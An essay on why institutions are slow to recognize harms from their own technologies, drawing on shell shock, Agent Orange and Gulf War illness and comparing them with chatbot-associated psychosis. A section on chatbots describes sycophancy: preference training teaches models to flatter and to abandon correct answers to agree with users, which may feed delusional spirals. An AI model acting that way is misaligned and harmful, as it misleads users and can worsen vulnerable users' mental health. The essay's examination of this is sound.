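# Why institutions are slow to recognize harms from their own technologies, and what that means for AI

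## What it means to recognize a harm

Institutions can take years or even decades to accept that a technology they use has hurt people. Some of the most complete histories of this come from armies. British soldiers in the First World War broke down under shellfire. American soldiers in Vietnam served in areas that their own aircraft had sprayed with the herbicide Agent Orange, and American veterans of the 1991 Gulf War came home with fatigue, pain and memory trouble that matched no disease their doctors knew. Governments argued for years over what, if anything, had happened to these people. A similar argument has begun over AI chatbots and the users who develop delusions during long conversations with them.

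The date when a government accepted a harm is hard to fix, because it may recognize the harm by one official test but not by another. By one count, the American government dealt quickly with Gulf War illness. *Ending the Wait for Toxic-Exposed Veterans*, a study by the veterans' organizations DAV and MOAA, reports that eight years passed between the first exposures in 1990 and the 1998 law that let sick Gulf veterans draw compensation without proving a cause. The average for the sixteen military exposures that have such a rule is 34.1 years. In *Statement on Signing Veterans Benefits Legislation*, Bill Clinton (1994) described an even earlier law to compensate veterans for "undiagnosed illnesses possibly incurred" in the Gulf.

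By another measure, the government was very slow to recognize the illness. In the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Compensation for Certain Undiagnosed Illnesses* (1995), the rule that put Clinton's law into effect, officials wrote that "Persian Gulf Syndrome" was not a disease the department recognized. The official American list of diagnostic codes did not include Gulf War illness until 1 October 2025, nearly thirty-one years after the country passed the law to pay veterans for it. Under the 1995 rule, a diagnosis could even work against a veteran, because once a doctor made one, payment under the rule stopped and the department had to look for another ground on which to pay.

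### The four steps and who decides them

An institution recognizes a harm in four steps. It admits the exposure, names the illness, accepts that the exposure caused it, and provides a remedy, which may be money or a change in its practice. These steps resemble what an American veteran has to show to receive disability pay. DAV and MOAA list three proofs: an event during service, a present disability, and a link between them that is at least as likely as not. A veteran who has all three receives payment.

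Admitting the exposure falls to whoever keeps the exposure record, the data on who was exposed to the suspected cause, when, and to how much of it. In wartime that is the military. After the Gulf War, American soldiers blew up captured Iraqi rockets at a depot called Khamisiyah, and some of the rockets held nerve agent. By the Department of Defense's own account, it learned in November 1991 that United Nations inspectors had found chemical weapons there. In June 1996, it publicly confirmed that US soldiers had destroyed such weapons.

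Doctors and the committees that maintain lists of diseases decide what an illness is called. In the United States, a federal committee hears proposals for new diagnostic codes, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announces the result. *Q&A About the New Gulf War Illness Diagnostic Code* (2025), an account by the advocacy group Veterans for Common Sense, reports that the campaign for a code began on 16 June 2022, the day its founders learned that people outside government could apply for one. They filed in December of that year. The lack of a code is therefore poor evidence that officials spent thirty years refusing one, since for much of that time the people who most wanted it did not know they could apply.

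Officials decide whether a technology caused a harm, after scientists advise them. Under the Agent Orange Act of 1991, the Institute of Medicine, an independent scientific body, reviewed the research on herbicides and disease, and the Department of Veterans Affairs then had 60 days to consider each disease. The Congressional Research Service's *Veterans Exposed to Agent Orange* explains that the test was a "positive association" between herbicide and disease. This is a much weaker standard than proof that the herbicide causes the disease.

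Remedies come from legislatures, government departments and courts, which need not act together. The companies that made Agent Orange settled a lawsuit by veterans for $180 million in 1984, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Agent Orange Settlement Fund*, seven years before Congress passed its main compensation law. The government took no part in the settlement.

A legal rule called the presumption of service connection allows a remedy to come before the other steps, so a government can pay for a harm while its scientists still doubt it. The rule treats a veteran's listed disease as caused by service, without individual proof. A veteran who served in a place and period the rule covers, and who later has a disease on the list, is entitled to payment unless the government can show that something else caused it. The Congressional Research Service describes presumptions as a way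 to make policy when science cannot reach certainty soon enough to help the claimants.

An institution can also concede an exposure but deny that it did damage. In July 1997 the Pentagon announced that 98,910 soldiers might have been exposed to nerve agent from Khamisiyah. In the same briefing, its spokesman said that long-term health problems were unlikely, according to DVIDS's *DoD Says 98,910 Exposed to Low Levels of Nerve Agent* (1997). A legal remedy may also reach few people. When the Department of Veterans Affairs later gave Gulf veterans more time for their symptoms to appear, 28,285 of them were drawing disability compensation. The department's *VA Expands Compensation Benefits for Gulf War Veterans* reports that 803 were paid for undiagnosed illness.

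### Three wars and a consumer product

The technology behind shell shock was high-explosive artillery, and the first reports came within months. Charles Glass' *Revisiting the Mental Health Fallout from the Unprecedented Horror* reports that in December 1914 the British forces lost a tenth of their front-line officers and 4% of other ranks to "nervous and mental shock". The next year Charles Myers, an army doctor, brought the soldiers' phrase "shell shock" into medical print with an account of three men, which *Understanding blast-induced neurotrauma* summarizes. *Mr. Gilbert's World Tour*, a history of disabled veterans, reports that by 1921 about 65,000 British veterans were drawing pensions for neurasthenia, an older term for nervous exhaustion. But a War Office committee wanted the name "shell shock" abolished and advised that no mental breakdown should count as a battle casualty, according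 to *The Report of the War Office Committee on "Shell-Shock"* (1922), a summary in a medical journal. Of the four harms, this one was least the institution's own, since most of the shells came from enemy guns. But the army kept its men in the trenches under those guns, and the committee listed noise, lost sleep, fatigue and bad food among the things that wore them down.

The United States exposed its own ground troops, as well as Vietnamese villagers, to Agent Orange. Between 1962 and 1971, the US Air Force sprayed nearly 19 million gallons of herbicide over Vietnam to strip the forest of cover. At least 11 million gallons were Agent Orange, which contained dioxin, a highly toxic by-product of its manufacture. Veterans filed the first claims in 1977. The Pentagon at first held that it could identify only a limited number of exposed men, such as the crews of the spray planes. After congressional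 auditors published a report in 1979, it accepted that ground troops had been exposed too. In 1991, 29 years after the spraying began, Congress established a legal presumption that exposure had caused certain diseases in Vietnam veterans, and it was still adding diseases to the list in 2022.

The Gulf War is a mixed case. Nearly 700,000 American troops served in it, and a quarter to a third of them have Gulf War illness, according to Lopez, writing for the University of California. Veterans began to report symptoms soon after they came home. The War Horse, a military news outlet, lists the leading suspected causes as anti-nerve-gas pills issued by the army, pesticides, and nerve agents such as sarin. The pills and pesticides were the American side's own. The nerve agent was Iraqi, but American demolition charges released it at Khamisiyah. Compensation came in 1994, admission of the nerve-agent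 exposure in 1996, and a diagnostic code for the illness in 2025.

Chatbots differ from all of these because a company sells the technology to the public. ChatGPT, the first to reach a mass audience, appeared in late 2022, and by 2025 newspapers were reporting on users who had come to believe that they had made a great discovery, or that the program was conscious and loved them. Doctors have since published individual cases. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term AI-associated psychosis for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use, because the term makes no claim about cause. The popular name is "AI psychosis", which was not a recognized diagnosis as of August 2026. Some remedy has nonetheless begun. Companies have added safeguards, and in December 2025 the association of US state attorneys general wrote to the leading developers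 to demand more. The record of exposure is the log of conversations, which the companies hold.

### Why a chatbot might agree with a delusion

A chatbot is a program built on a large language model, which is software trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. The raw model is poor at conversation, so developers tune it. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. Au Yeung and colleagues cite research in which raters preferred answers that matched their own beliefs, whether or not the answers were accurate. If raters choose the more flattering of two equally useful answers 55 times in 100, training on a great many of these comparisons teaches the model to flatter, though nobody intended it.

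The result is called sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user rather than tell the truth. Au Yeung and colleagues describe a test with mathematical and medical questions in which models gave up a correct answer to fit the user's wrong one in 14.66% of cases. This is a nuisance in arithmetic, but when a user has begun to suspect that he is a prophet, it may feed a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which the user grows more and more certain of a false belief. He hints at the idea, the chatbot elaborates, and he comes back with a bolder version. This mechanism makes the harm plausible, but finding out whether it makes people ill who would otherwise have stayed well requires a different kind of evidence.

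### How to tell a harm from a coincidence

That evidence comes from epidemiology, the study of who falls ill and why. Most of the disputes in all four cases depend on six of its ideas.

A large number of cases is little evidence of harm without the *base rate*, which is how often an illness occurs in people regardless of their exposure. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If, for example, 5 in every 10,000 people show such signs in any week whether or not they use a chatbot, then 400,000 of those users would have shown them anyway. If the true rate is 7 in 10,000, it accounts for all 560,000.

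The usual way to deal with this is to compare two groups. *Relative risk* is the rate of illness among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable unexposed people. If 30 of 10,000 soldiers exposed to the herbicide get a certain cancer, and 20 of 10,000 similar unexposed soldiers do, the relative risk is 1.5. Ten of the thirty cancers are extra, but there may be no test that can show which ten. Presumptions exist largely because each of the thirty men, if asked to prove that the herbicide made him ill, would probably fail.

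The hardest part of that definition to satisfy is "comparable", because of *confounding*, which occurs when a third factor makes exposure and illness go together without one causing the other. Suppose the herbicide is harmless, and the cancer strikes 60 in 10,000 smokers and 10 in 10,000 non-smokers. If 40% of the sprayed men smoke and only 20% of the others do, the sprayed group will have 30 cancers and the unsprayed group 20. Those are the same figures as before, even though the spray caused none of the cancers. With chatbots, the worry is that people who are already becoming unwell may talk to them more.

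When no one kept exposure records, investigators have to rely on people's memories, which are subject to *recall bias*, the tendency of ill people to remember or report more exposure than healthy people do. For example, 40 of 100 sick veterans and 40 of 100 healthy ones might have used a certain pesticide. The sick veterans have thought back over the war many times, looking for a cause of their illness, and 36 of them report using the pesticide, compared with only 20 of the healthy ones. The sick group therefore appears almost twice as exposed, even though the true rates are the same.

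A careful study can miss a real harm because of *latency*, the time between exposure and illness. Suppose a chemical causes 20 extra cancers among every 1,000 men who handled it, but only 2 of the 20 appear in the first ten years. Doctors who examine the men at ten years will report in good faith that they found almost no sign of harm.

The last element is the *case definition*, the written rule that decides who counts as having the illness. The Gulf War proposal in the CDC's *ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee Meeting* (2024) required at least six months of symptoms in three or more of six areas, such as pain, sleep and digestion. Its proposers reported that veterans who went to the Gulf and veterans of the same period who did not were equally likely to have symptoms in one or two areas, and that the groups differed markedly only in symptoms across three or more. As an invented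 example, suppose that in each group of 1,000, 300 people have symptoms in one or two areas, while 300 of those who went and 100 of those who did not have symptoms in three or more. A definition that counts anyone with a symptom gives 600 cases against 400, a relative risk of 1.5, while one that requires three or more areas gives a relative risk of 3. In 1994 a panel of outside experts had concluded that no single definition of the Gulf illnesses was possible, and until there was one, nobody could calculate a relative risk that others had to accept.

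### Four views of the delay

People explain slow recognition in four ways. The first is that officials and doctors blame the sufferer, attributing the illness to weak nerves or bad character, and so never look hard at the technology. The second is that institutions protect themselves, because those who would have to pay, or answer for what they did, often hold the records and set the standard of proof. The third is that the evidence was hard to read, and honest people working from poor records and vague symptoms could not have known much sooner. The fourth is that waiting was right, because an institution that acts on every suspicion will also act on false alarms, which harms people too.

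## Shell shock and the view that institutions blame the sufferer

When an illness leaves no visible wound, a doctor can look for its cause in what happened to the patient or in the patient himself. An army that has sent a man under shellfire has an incentive to blame the man. If he broke down because of weak nerves, bad heredity or a wish to go home, then a proper soldier could have borne the shelling, and the army need not pay him or change how it fights. This explanation is also very hard to disprove, because officers have no measure of a man's weakness apart from his collapse. When two men sit through the same barrage and one collapses, the officers conclude that he was the weaker.

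Doctors can blame a patient without being cruel or dishonest if they look first at his character, find a fault there, and stop looking for other causes. Shell shock is a good test of the view that institutions blame the sufferer because army doctors wrote so much down, including their opinions of the men.

### Three men at Le Touquet

Charles Myers was directing Cambridge's psychological laboratory when he volunteered for a war hospital in the casino at Le Touquet, on the French coast. *A Contribution to the Study of Shellshock* (Myers, 1915), published in *The Lancet* on 13 February, describes three soldiers he examined there. A 20-year-old private had got caught in barbed wire while shells burst around him, and one cut away his haversack. A 25-year-old corporal said that a shell had blown in his trench and buried him for 18 hours. Another shell had thrown a 23-year-old private off a 15-foot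 heap of bricks. All three lost part of their sight and much of their smell and taste, and two could not remember what had followed the explosion. Myers was puzzled that their hearing was almost normal, since the shells had been loud.

Myers tested the men's taste with strong solutions of sugar, salt and acid, and mapped each eye's field of vision. He also recorded his opinions of them. In his opinion, the first man had a "nervous temperament". He wrote that the corporal had led a "fast" life, took whisky to sleep and had trouble at home, and the corporal's manner did not give Myers confidence in his reliability. Myers checked the corporal's story with other patients. One, from the same regiment, said the corporal could not have lain in the trench for more than an hour. Another confirmed part of his account of where he had gone next.

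So doubts about the patient's character entered the medical literature along with the term "shell shock", in a sympathetic doctor's notes. That fits the idea that blaming the patient is a habit of medicine better than the idea that the army's interests produced the blame, because in early 1915 the army had hardly begun to think about the problem.

Myers concluded, on reasonable evidence, that the cases were closely related to "hysteria", the term then in use for bodily symptoms with a mental origin. The corporal's charts showed a very narrow field of vision, yet he never bumped into things and could box. Under light hypnosis, his sight, smell and memory came back over about two weeks. But the label carried a stigma for soldiers. *War Psychiatry and Shell Shock* (Reid, 2019) explains that most doctors still thought of hysteria as a women's disease, and that German psychiatrists had applied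 the term to working-class men they considered "work-shy".

### Blast or fear

Other doctors thought the explosion itself had injured these men. Frederick Mott, a neuropathologist working for the War Office, argued that a blast could damage the brain and spinal cord without breaking the skin. Some suspected carbon monoxide poisoning from shells that had only partly detonated. Doctors who accepted a physical cause saw the patient as a wounded man, which was kinder to him.

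Myers (1916), in *Contributions to the Study of Shell Shock*, wrote that the disorders were "not immediately attributable to violence, gas poisoning, or other physical causes" and usually came from intense fear or horror. He was persuaded because many men who had been nowhere near an explosion had the same symptoms as men who had been close to one. Bolus (1935), an army doctor looking back, made the same observation in *Some Notes on Shell Shock* about sufferers who "never saw a shell fired in anger".

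Doctors slowly came to accept Myers's view, at least partly because of the evidence. *'Shell shock' Revisited* (Linden and Jones, 2014) draws on the notes of all 462 servicemen admitted with such disorders between 1914 and 1919 to the National Hospital in London, the country's leading centre for neurology. Fewer of the hospital's doctors believed in a physical cause as the war went on, because research kept failing to find one. They never agreed on what the illness was, however. The emotional theory also suited an army short of men, since a frightened soldier might recover with rest and return to the front, while a brain-damaged one would not.

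If men far from any shell fell ill in the same way, blast was not necessary for the illness, but it may still have caused the illness in some of the men who were close. Myers's three patients had all been close. In its account of his paper, the University of Cambridge (2015) suggests that their loss of smell could have come from a torn nerve. But it also notes that the third man's eyesight improved to nearly normal when doctors encouraged him and gave him weak lenses almost at random. A damaged eye or nerve would not respond to that. Nobody can now say how much physical injury these men had.

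### A wound or a sickness

The army had to decide who counted as wounded before the doctors agreed about shell shock. In late 1915 it divided shell shock into two kinds, according to the Western Front Association's *Shell Shock*. "Shell Shock (W)" meant that an exploding shell had wounded the man. It entitled him to a wound stripe, a strip of gold braid showing that he had shed blood for his country, and possibly to a pension. "Shell Shock (S)" meant sickness and entitled him to neither. In July 1916 a member of Parliament asked whether men sent home with shell shock, rheumatism, pneumonia or trench fever would get the stripe. The minister replied that there would be no badge for sickness, according to the record of debates (Hansard, 1916).

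Two men with the same tremor could therefore go home with different standing, depending on how far each had been from a shell. *The Shock of War*, in Smithsonian Magazine, reports that specialists were still sorting patients by that rule in 1917. Applying it required a record of whether each man had been near an explosion. Regimental doctors were supposed to keep that record, but they rarely did in the middle of a battle.

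Social class may also have affected the diagnosis, but this is less certain. Reid writes that British doctors normally called officers neurasthenic and prescribed rest, but more often called ordinary soldiers hysterical and treated them more harshly. Linden and Jones cite a study of records from two Canadian hospitals in Britain in which neither diagnosis nor treatment depended on class. The pattern was therefore not universal, though Canadian doctors may have behaved differently from British ones.

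Some soldiers distrusted the system. Reid describes a man in the trenches in 1916 who was too frightened to speak. His friends slapped him, tickled him and poured boiling tea over him until he shrieked, because they wanted to spare him from the doctors.

### How the count fell

The Battle of the Somme, from July to November 1916, produced far more shell shock cases than the army could handle. In *Shell shock cover-up at Passchendaele*, Downing estimates that there were between 53,000 and 63,000, assuming they made up 17–20% of the wounded. On 21 November, three days after the fighting ended, the head of the army's medical services announced that doctors should stop using the term "shell shock" and never record nervous cases as battle casualties.

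A fuller order followed on 7 June 1917. A Danish teaching website reprints its text in his2rie.dk's *Ordre vedrørende officerer og andre grader uden synlige skader, 1917*. It changed the count in stages:

- A regimental doctor who had to send a man away wrote no diagnosis on his card, only "NYDN", for "Not Yet Diagnosed, Nervous".
- The man went to a special hospital, which asked his commanding officer for a written account of what had happened to him. Busy officers answered when they could, and Downing reports that patients waited for days.
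- Only the officer commanding the special hospital could order that a case be classed as shell shock. Until he did, nobody was to write the term in any document, or even say it.
- The army's casualty office then notified the man's unit, which could at last report him as "shell shock (wounded)".

The last rule appears in instructions of 31 July 1917, the day the Battle of Passchendaele began. NZETC's *The New Zealand Medical Service in the Great War 1914-1918* reproduces them. (The New Zealanders took the final N to stand for "non-effective".) The instructions also required doctors to keep their opinion of the case from the patient and to "assume an air of optimism".

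As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 men break down in each of two battles, and 400 in each had been close to a shell. In the first battle, under the 1915 rules, doctors mark those 400 as wounded, and the army counts them as battle casualties. In the second, under the 1917 order, doctors mark all 1,000 men "NYDN", and the army counts none of them at first. The special hospital receives enough paperwork to classify 100 of them as shell shock. The other 900 go back to duty, to other hospitals or to jobs at the base, and never appear in the casualty returns. An official comparing the two battles would see recorded cases fall by three-quarters, although just as many men broke down.

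The official figure for Passchendaele was 5,346 cases, under 3.5% of the wounded. Downing calls this a cover-up, and even the army's official medical history found the number very low. *Shell shock* (Jones, Thomas and Ironside, 2007) reports that the special centre for a single British army, the Fifth, treated about 5,000 cases between August and October 1917. A second centre, at Arques, took in over 600 on 31 July alone. The official figure may therefore cover only one army's centre, in which case Downing's comparison with the Somme sets an estimate for the whole force beside a count for part of it. The number of cases may also have fallen, which an article in the East Anglian Daily Times credits to regular rotation out of the line and officers who understood the condition better. Because the army changed its counting and its practice at about the same time, nobody can now separate the two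 effects.

After the First World War, a government committee tried to find out how many men had suffered from shell shock but could not obtain reliable statistics. In November 1917, the army had refused Myers permission to publish a paper on the subject, under orders to keep it out of the newspapers. American officials were similarly secretive in the Second World War. *The Darker Side of American Military Mental Healthcare—Part Three* (Russell, Schaubel and Figley, 2018) quotes a memorandum of April 1944 that classified all figures on psychiatric casualties.

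This kind of secrecy is different from blame, because an army can believe that its men are truly ill and still hide how many there are to protect morale or its reputation. Some of the best-known evidence about shell shock is therefore better evidence that institutions protect themselves than that they blame the sufferer.

### What the army doctors had in their favour

Commanders believed that shell shock spread. They thought a nervous man made those around him nervous, and that a soldier who saw a friend sent to the rear might try to follow him. This belief led some commanders to treat sufferers harshly. The 11th Border Regiment had heavy losses on the first day of the Somme. A week later, so many of its men were suffering from shell shock that the battalion failed to attack, and its divisional commander told the men that they had brought disgrace on themselves.

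There was some evidence for the belief. Doctors at the base hospitals noticed that a man's symptoms multiplied the longer he stayed and the further he travelled from the front. Jones and colleagues found that breakdowns at Arques peaked among men who had served exactly 12 or 24 months, and they suspect some of these men had decided they had done their share. Both observations suggest that a patient's expectations could affect how ill he became, though neither means that the men were pretending. A doctor who believed that expectations mattered had an honest reason to avoid an alarming name for the condition.

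The army's best argument was that treatment near the front worked. At the end of 1916 it set up four special centres closer to the fighting than the base hospitals, though the one at Arques was about 28 miles from the front at Ypres. Men got rest, hot food and exercise that built up to route marches, and the staff told them to expect to return. The centres' doctors published impressive results. Jones and colleagues compared those results with the admission and discharge books from Arques, which recorded where every patient went.

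| Centre | Period | Cases | Returned to duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Army | November–December 1917 | not stated | 91%, its doctor's claim |
| Third Army | 22 months to October 1918 | 4,235 | 63.5%, its doctor's calculation |
| Fifth Army | August–October 1917 | about 5,000 | 55%, its doctor's estimate |
| Arques (First and Second Armies) | January–November 1917 | 3,580 | 16.9%, from the hospital's books |

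The centre at Arques kept most of its 3,580 patients in the army but returned few directly to the trenches. Of these men, 606 (17%) went back to duty with their units. Another 35% went to convalescent depots, about a fifth to other hospitals and a fifth to jobs at the base.

Arques may have done worse than the others, since it operated during some of the year's heaviest fighting, and the consulting neurologist Gordon Holmes closed it in November. Some of the men in the depots may have reached the front later, although the one depot that Jones and colleagues could trace seems to have sent very few. Even so, the published claims look inflated. Doctors competed, "viciously" by one account, over whose methods sent back the most men, and they seldom distinguished men who returned to the trenches from men sent to work in storerooms. Hospital figures from England are closer to those from Arques.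 *Psychiatric battle casualties* (Jones and Wessely, 2001) reports that the military psychiatric hospital at Maghull returned 20.9% of its patients to duty in the year to June 1917, and that its senior doctor thought few of them fit to fight.

The relapse figures are weaker still. The hospital at Arques readmitted 15 of the 606 men, or 2.5%, shortly after they left. Holmes audited three centres and found that 10% of patients had been admitted for shell shock before. At a hospital in Rouen, 27% of 150 cases had broken down earlier in the war. These percentages measure different things, and none of them counts men who relapsed and then deserted or came back with another diagnosis. An American army doctor who followed 393 treated soldiers in Italy in 1945 found that two-thirds of those who relapsed left the line in ways like these.

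The inflated figures had a cost. If nine men in ten recover within a few weeks, the tenth begins to look unwilling.

### The committee and the pensions

The War Office's own committee, led by Lord Southborough, could find no statistics. It reported in 1922 and wanted to abolish the name "shell shock". According to extracts in The National Archives' *War office report on ‘Shell shock’*, the members thought the term "wholly misleading" because some patients had not been within hearing of a shell-burst and others had fallen ill during training.

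One witness told the committee that he was "not prepared to draw a distinction between cowardice and 'shell-shock'". He explained that fear, if stimulated constantly or very intensely, can pass into a state of over-action that the man no longer controls. He was describing an injury, though writers on the subject could easily mistake his remark for contempt. Lord Gort, a much-decorated officer, came closer to blaming the men. He told the committee that shell shock would hardly exist in a unit with strong morale.

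The committee in effect accepted that the war had caused the illness but refused to give the sufferer the status of a wounded man. It recommended short tours in the front line, home leave, and early rest for anyone who showed signs of strain, which makes sense only if trench warfare itself wore men down. But it would count a man as a battle casualty only if he had lost consciousness and also showed physical damage, such as a burst eardrum. It wrote that no soldier should think a breakdown was "an honourable avenue to escape from the battlefield".

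Pension boards applied a similar distinction. If a board decided that a man's breakdown came wholly from his service, it classed the illness as "attributed", and he might draw a pension for years. If it decided that the war had worsened an existing weakness, it classed the illness as "aggravated", and the pension could only be temporary. Downing gives the case of Robert Dent, a Northumberland miner who had a mild breakdown on the Somme, recovered, and went back to the pit. In 1924 he collapsed and entered a mental hospital. The Ministry of Pensions found no evidence connecting the two illnesses and gave way only after his vicar, an ex-serviceman, took up the case.

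### The executed men

In 2006 Parliament pardoned 306 British and Commonwealth soldiers whom the army had shot for military offences during the war, including 266 for desertion and 18 for cowardice. Harry Farr, whose family led the campaign for pardons, had spent months in hospital with shell shock in 1915. After he refused to go forward in 1916, a court martial convicted him of cowardice, and a firing squad shot him that October.

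The 306 men put to death were not all sick, though the number is sometimes treated as a count of sick men. Some had struck officers or fallen asleep on guard, and some deserters no longer wanted to fight. Parliament pardoned all of them by category of offence, without reviewing each case, and left the convictions standing. The defence secretary, Des Browne, accepted that no one could tell from the surviving evidence which convictions had been unjust. Farr's case still shows how much could depend on whether an officer saw a man's fear as a symptom or as a crime.

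### Was it the men?

Reid writes that doctors generally assumed that men who developed war neurosis had some predisposition to it. The assumption has some merit, since most soldiers in a given trench did not break down, and those who did must have differed from the others in some way. The idea has persisted. Officials later offered stress as an explanation for Gulf War illness, and AI companies have pointed to the prior vulnerability of some of their users.

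The United States based policy on the belief that soldiers broke down because they were predisposed to, and the results tested that belief. *The Darker Side of Military Mental Healthcare Part One* (Russell, Schaubel and Figley, 2018) describes a 1921 law that ended compensation for conditions that officials believed soldiers had before joining the army. In the Second World War, psychiatrists examined recruits, rejected over 1.6 million as likely to break down, and kept another million away from the war zones. American hospitals still admitted about 1.25 million service members for war stress, more than the 1.08 million whom the enemy killed or wounded. The screening may have been poor at finding the vulnerable, and doctors were by then looking harder for these cases, but a small number of weak men cannot account for so many admissions.

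The intensity of the fighting did predict breakdown. The centre at Arques admitted 106 men in January 1917, when its sector was quiet, and 1,135 in June, when the army attacked Messines Ridge. Jones and Wessely found that psychiatric casualties in several campaigns rose and fell with the number of killed and wounded. They also report that a Canadian division received orders before its second battle in Italy in 1944 to take a severe disciplinary line with psychiatric cases, on the theory that laxness caused them. Such cases made up 22.1% of casualties in the first battle and 23.2% in the second. No two battles are quite alike, so this is a rough test, but if laxness had caused the cases, their share should have fallen.

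Lord Gort was partly right, however. In that division's first battle, the share ranged from 17% in one unit to 30% in another, and the intensity of the fighting did not fully explain the differences. The unit with the lowest share had seen hard combat, and observers credited its training. Leadership and preparation probably do protect soldiers, but the army is responsible for providing them, so it is odd to blame a soldier who collapses for lacking them.

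Predisposition and exposure can both contribute to the same illness. If one man in ten breaks down under a month of shelling, and none of the ten would have broken down at home, the shelling caused that man's illness, however unusual his nerves. The doctors who looked no further than his nerves mistook what made him more vulnerable than the other nine for the cause of his illness.

### What blast does to a brain

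Researchers have returned to Mott's idea that blast alone can injure the brain. In 2016 the pathologist Daniel Perl and his colleagues at the American military's medical university examined the brains of eight dead servicemen who had been exposed to explosions. The five who had lived for some time afterwards all had an unusual pattern of scarring at the boundaries between different kinds of tissue, where physics suggests a pressure wave would do damage. The three who had died soon after a blast had what looked like the early stage of the same scarring. The researchers did not find this pattern in civilians who had suffered ordinary blows to the head.

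Eight brains is a small sample, and they were not chosen at random. All five of the longer survivors had also been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, so the study cannot show whether the scars, the memories or both had made them ill. A larger study by Perl's group, published in 2022, gave reason for caution. It examined 225 military brains for a different condition, the degenerative disease that affects some boxers and American football players. Only 10 had it: 3 of the 45 men with a history of blast exposure and 7 of the 180 without. All 10 had played contact sports.

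Researchers have also begun to study soldiers whose own weapons expose them to blast. A 2024 study by a group at Massachusetts General Hospital examined 30 serving members of American special operations forces. Those with more exposure showed differences in a part of the brain that helps regulate emotion, and they reported a worse quality of life. The study had no unexposed comparison group, and it is open to recall bias because the men reported their own past exposure.

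Doctors still cannot diagnose such an injury reliably in a living person. Roll Call's *Defense funding to research troops' brain injuries shrank since 2025* reports the Food and Drug Administration's position that ordinary scans miss some brain injuries. Doctors in 1916 who took the lack of visible damage as proof that there was none therefore went beyond their evidence. It is still unclear how many shell-shocked men had a physical injury. Men who had never been near a shell fell ill too, and others recovered their sight or speech in minutes or days, too quickly for scarred tissue to have been the cause. A special operations soldier who has fired heavy weapons for years is also a poor comparison for a private exposed to a single shell blast. Most likely, the army's hospitals held men suffering from brain damage, from fear and exhaustion, or from both, and no one could tell them apart.

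The war made a man ill whether a shell scarred his brain or six months of shelling wore out his nerves, so the difference hardly matters to the question of blame. The army chose to make honour and money depend on it, at a time when its doctors had no way to tell which had happened.

The modern American response is mixed. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to set safety limits for blast and to track each soldier's exposure, which would create the record that the British army never had. Yet Roll Call reported in July 2026 that the main defence programme for research on brain injury and psychological health received $175 million in the 2024 budget, nothing in 2025 and $40.5 million in 2026. The reduction was part of a wider cut that removed all new money for 23 of 35 diseases and disorders, so it is not a sign that officials doubt the injury.

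The cut came as cases were increasing. *The New Signature Wounds* (Chisholm, Stolz and Hennings, 2026) reports that by August 2026 nearly 700 American troops had been wounded in the war with Iran, most of them with brain injuries. The three are lawyers who represent veterans, and they propose a presumption of service connection for repeated exposure to blast. A gunner with failing memory would then not have to prove that the guns had caused it. They acknowledge that their firm could gain from the change.

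## Agent Orange and the view that institutions protect themselves

An institution can resist admitting a harm without thinking badly of the people who report it. Admitting the harm costs money, because one accepted claim invites thousands of similar claims. It can also supply evidence for a lawsuit, and it embarrasses whoever approved the technology. If the same institution keeps the exposure record, runs the research and judges the claims, its officials can delay the admission at every step, usually by asking for better evidence.

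This can happen without any official lying. Suppose ten officials in turn must approve a claim, and each rejects one in ten of the sound claims that reach him because he is slightly too careful with his own department's money. Only about 35 of every 100 sound claims would get past all ten.

Agent Orange is a good test of this view because the American government filled almost every role. The Air Force sprayed the herbicide and later studied the health of the men who had sprayed it. The Pentagon held the records of where planes and troops had been. The Veterans Administration (VA), now the Department of Veterans Affairs, judged veterans' claims and would have had to pay them. A White House working group supervised the research, and the Institute of Medicine's *Veterans and Agent Orange* (1994) lists the Pentagon, the VA and the president's budget office among the group's members.

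### The poison in the herbicide

Agent Orange was an equal mixture of two weedkillers, 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T, which American farmers had used since the 1940s. Both imitate plant hormones and make broad-leaved plants grow abnormally and die. The process that makes 2,4,5-T also produces a little TCDD, the most toxic of the chemicals called dioxins. Some batches of Agent Orange held under 0.05 parts per million of TCDD, and others held nearly 50. TCDD may last only hours on a leaf, but it can last for years in soil, and the human body stores it in fat.

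The military tested herbicides in Vietnam in 1961 and began regular spraying the next year, in an Air Force programme called Operation Ranch Hand. Its cargo planes flew at about 150 feet and sprayed three gallons on each acre, in strips 240 feet wide. They spread more than 95% of all the herbicide. Troops sprayed the rest from helicopters, trucks, riverboats and backpack sprayers, much of it around their own camps.

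American officials kept some distance from the spraying programme from the start. *The extent and patterns of usage of Agent Orange and other herbicides* (Stellman, Stellman and colleagues, 2003) describes a 1962 agreement under which the herbicides became South Vietnam's property when they entered the country. The planes carried removable insignia, and those that destroyed crops bore South Vietnamese markings. This suggests that officials worried about America's reputation, though probably because they feared accusations of chemical warfare, as nobody was yet saying that the spray might poison American soldiers.

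### Who knew what by 1970

The chemical industry had the first warnings. In 1949 a reactor at a Monsanto plant in West Virginia vented trichlorophenol, the raw material of 2,4,5-T, over the building and its workers. In 1957 a German dermatologist, Karl Schulz, linked TCDD to chloracne, a severe skin disease, after a laboratory assistant got some on his face. Schulz confirmed the link by putting TCDD on his own forearm. Documents from the veterans' later lawsuit show that in March 1965 Dow Chemical, whose own workers had developed chloracne, called other manufacturers to a meeting about toxic impurities in 2,4,5-T. The companies knew of a dangerous contaminant in the year Agent Orange came into use. But they were discussing a disease of factory workers, and the meeting is not evidence that they foresaw cancer in soldiers.

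Also in 1965, the National Cancer Institute hired a laboratory called Bionetics to test a range of pesticides on animals. High doses of 2,4,5-T caused malformations and stillbirths in mice, which Bionetics later traced to TCDD. The laboratory's report is dated 1968 and became public in 1969.

Scientists were already protesting against the spraying on other grounds. In February 1967 more than 5,000 of them, including 17 Nobel laureates, petitioned President Johnson to end it. A defence official told such critics that qualified scientists had judged there would be no seriously adverse consequences. That claim went beyond what anyone knew. The Pentagon then commissioned a review of some 1,500 papers, which could not reach a conclusion about long-term effects and called for more research.

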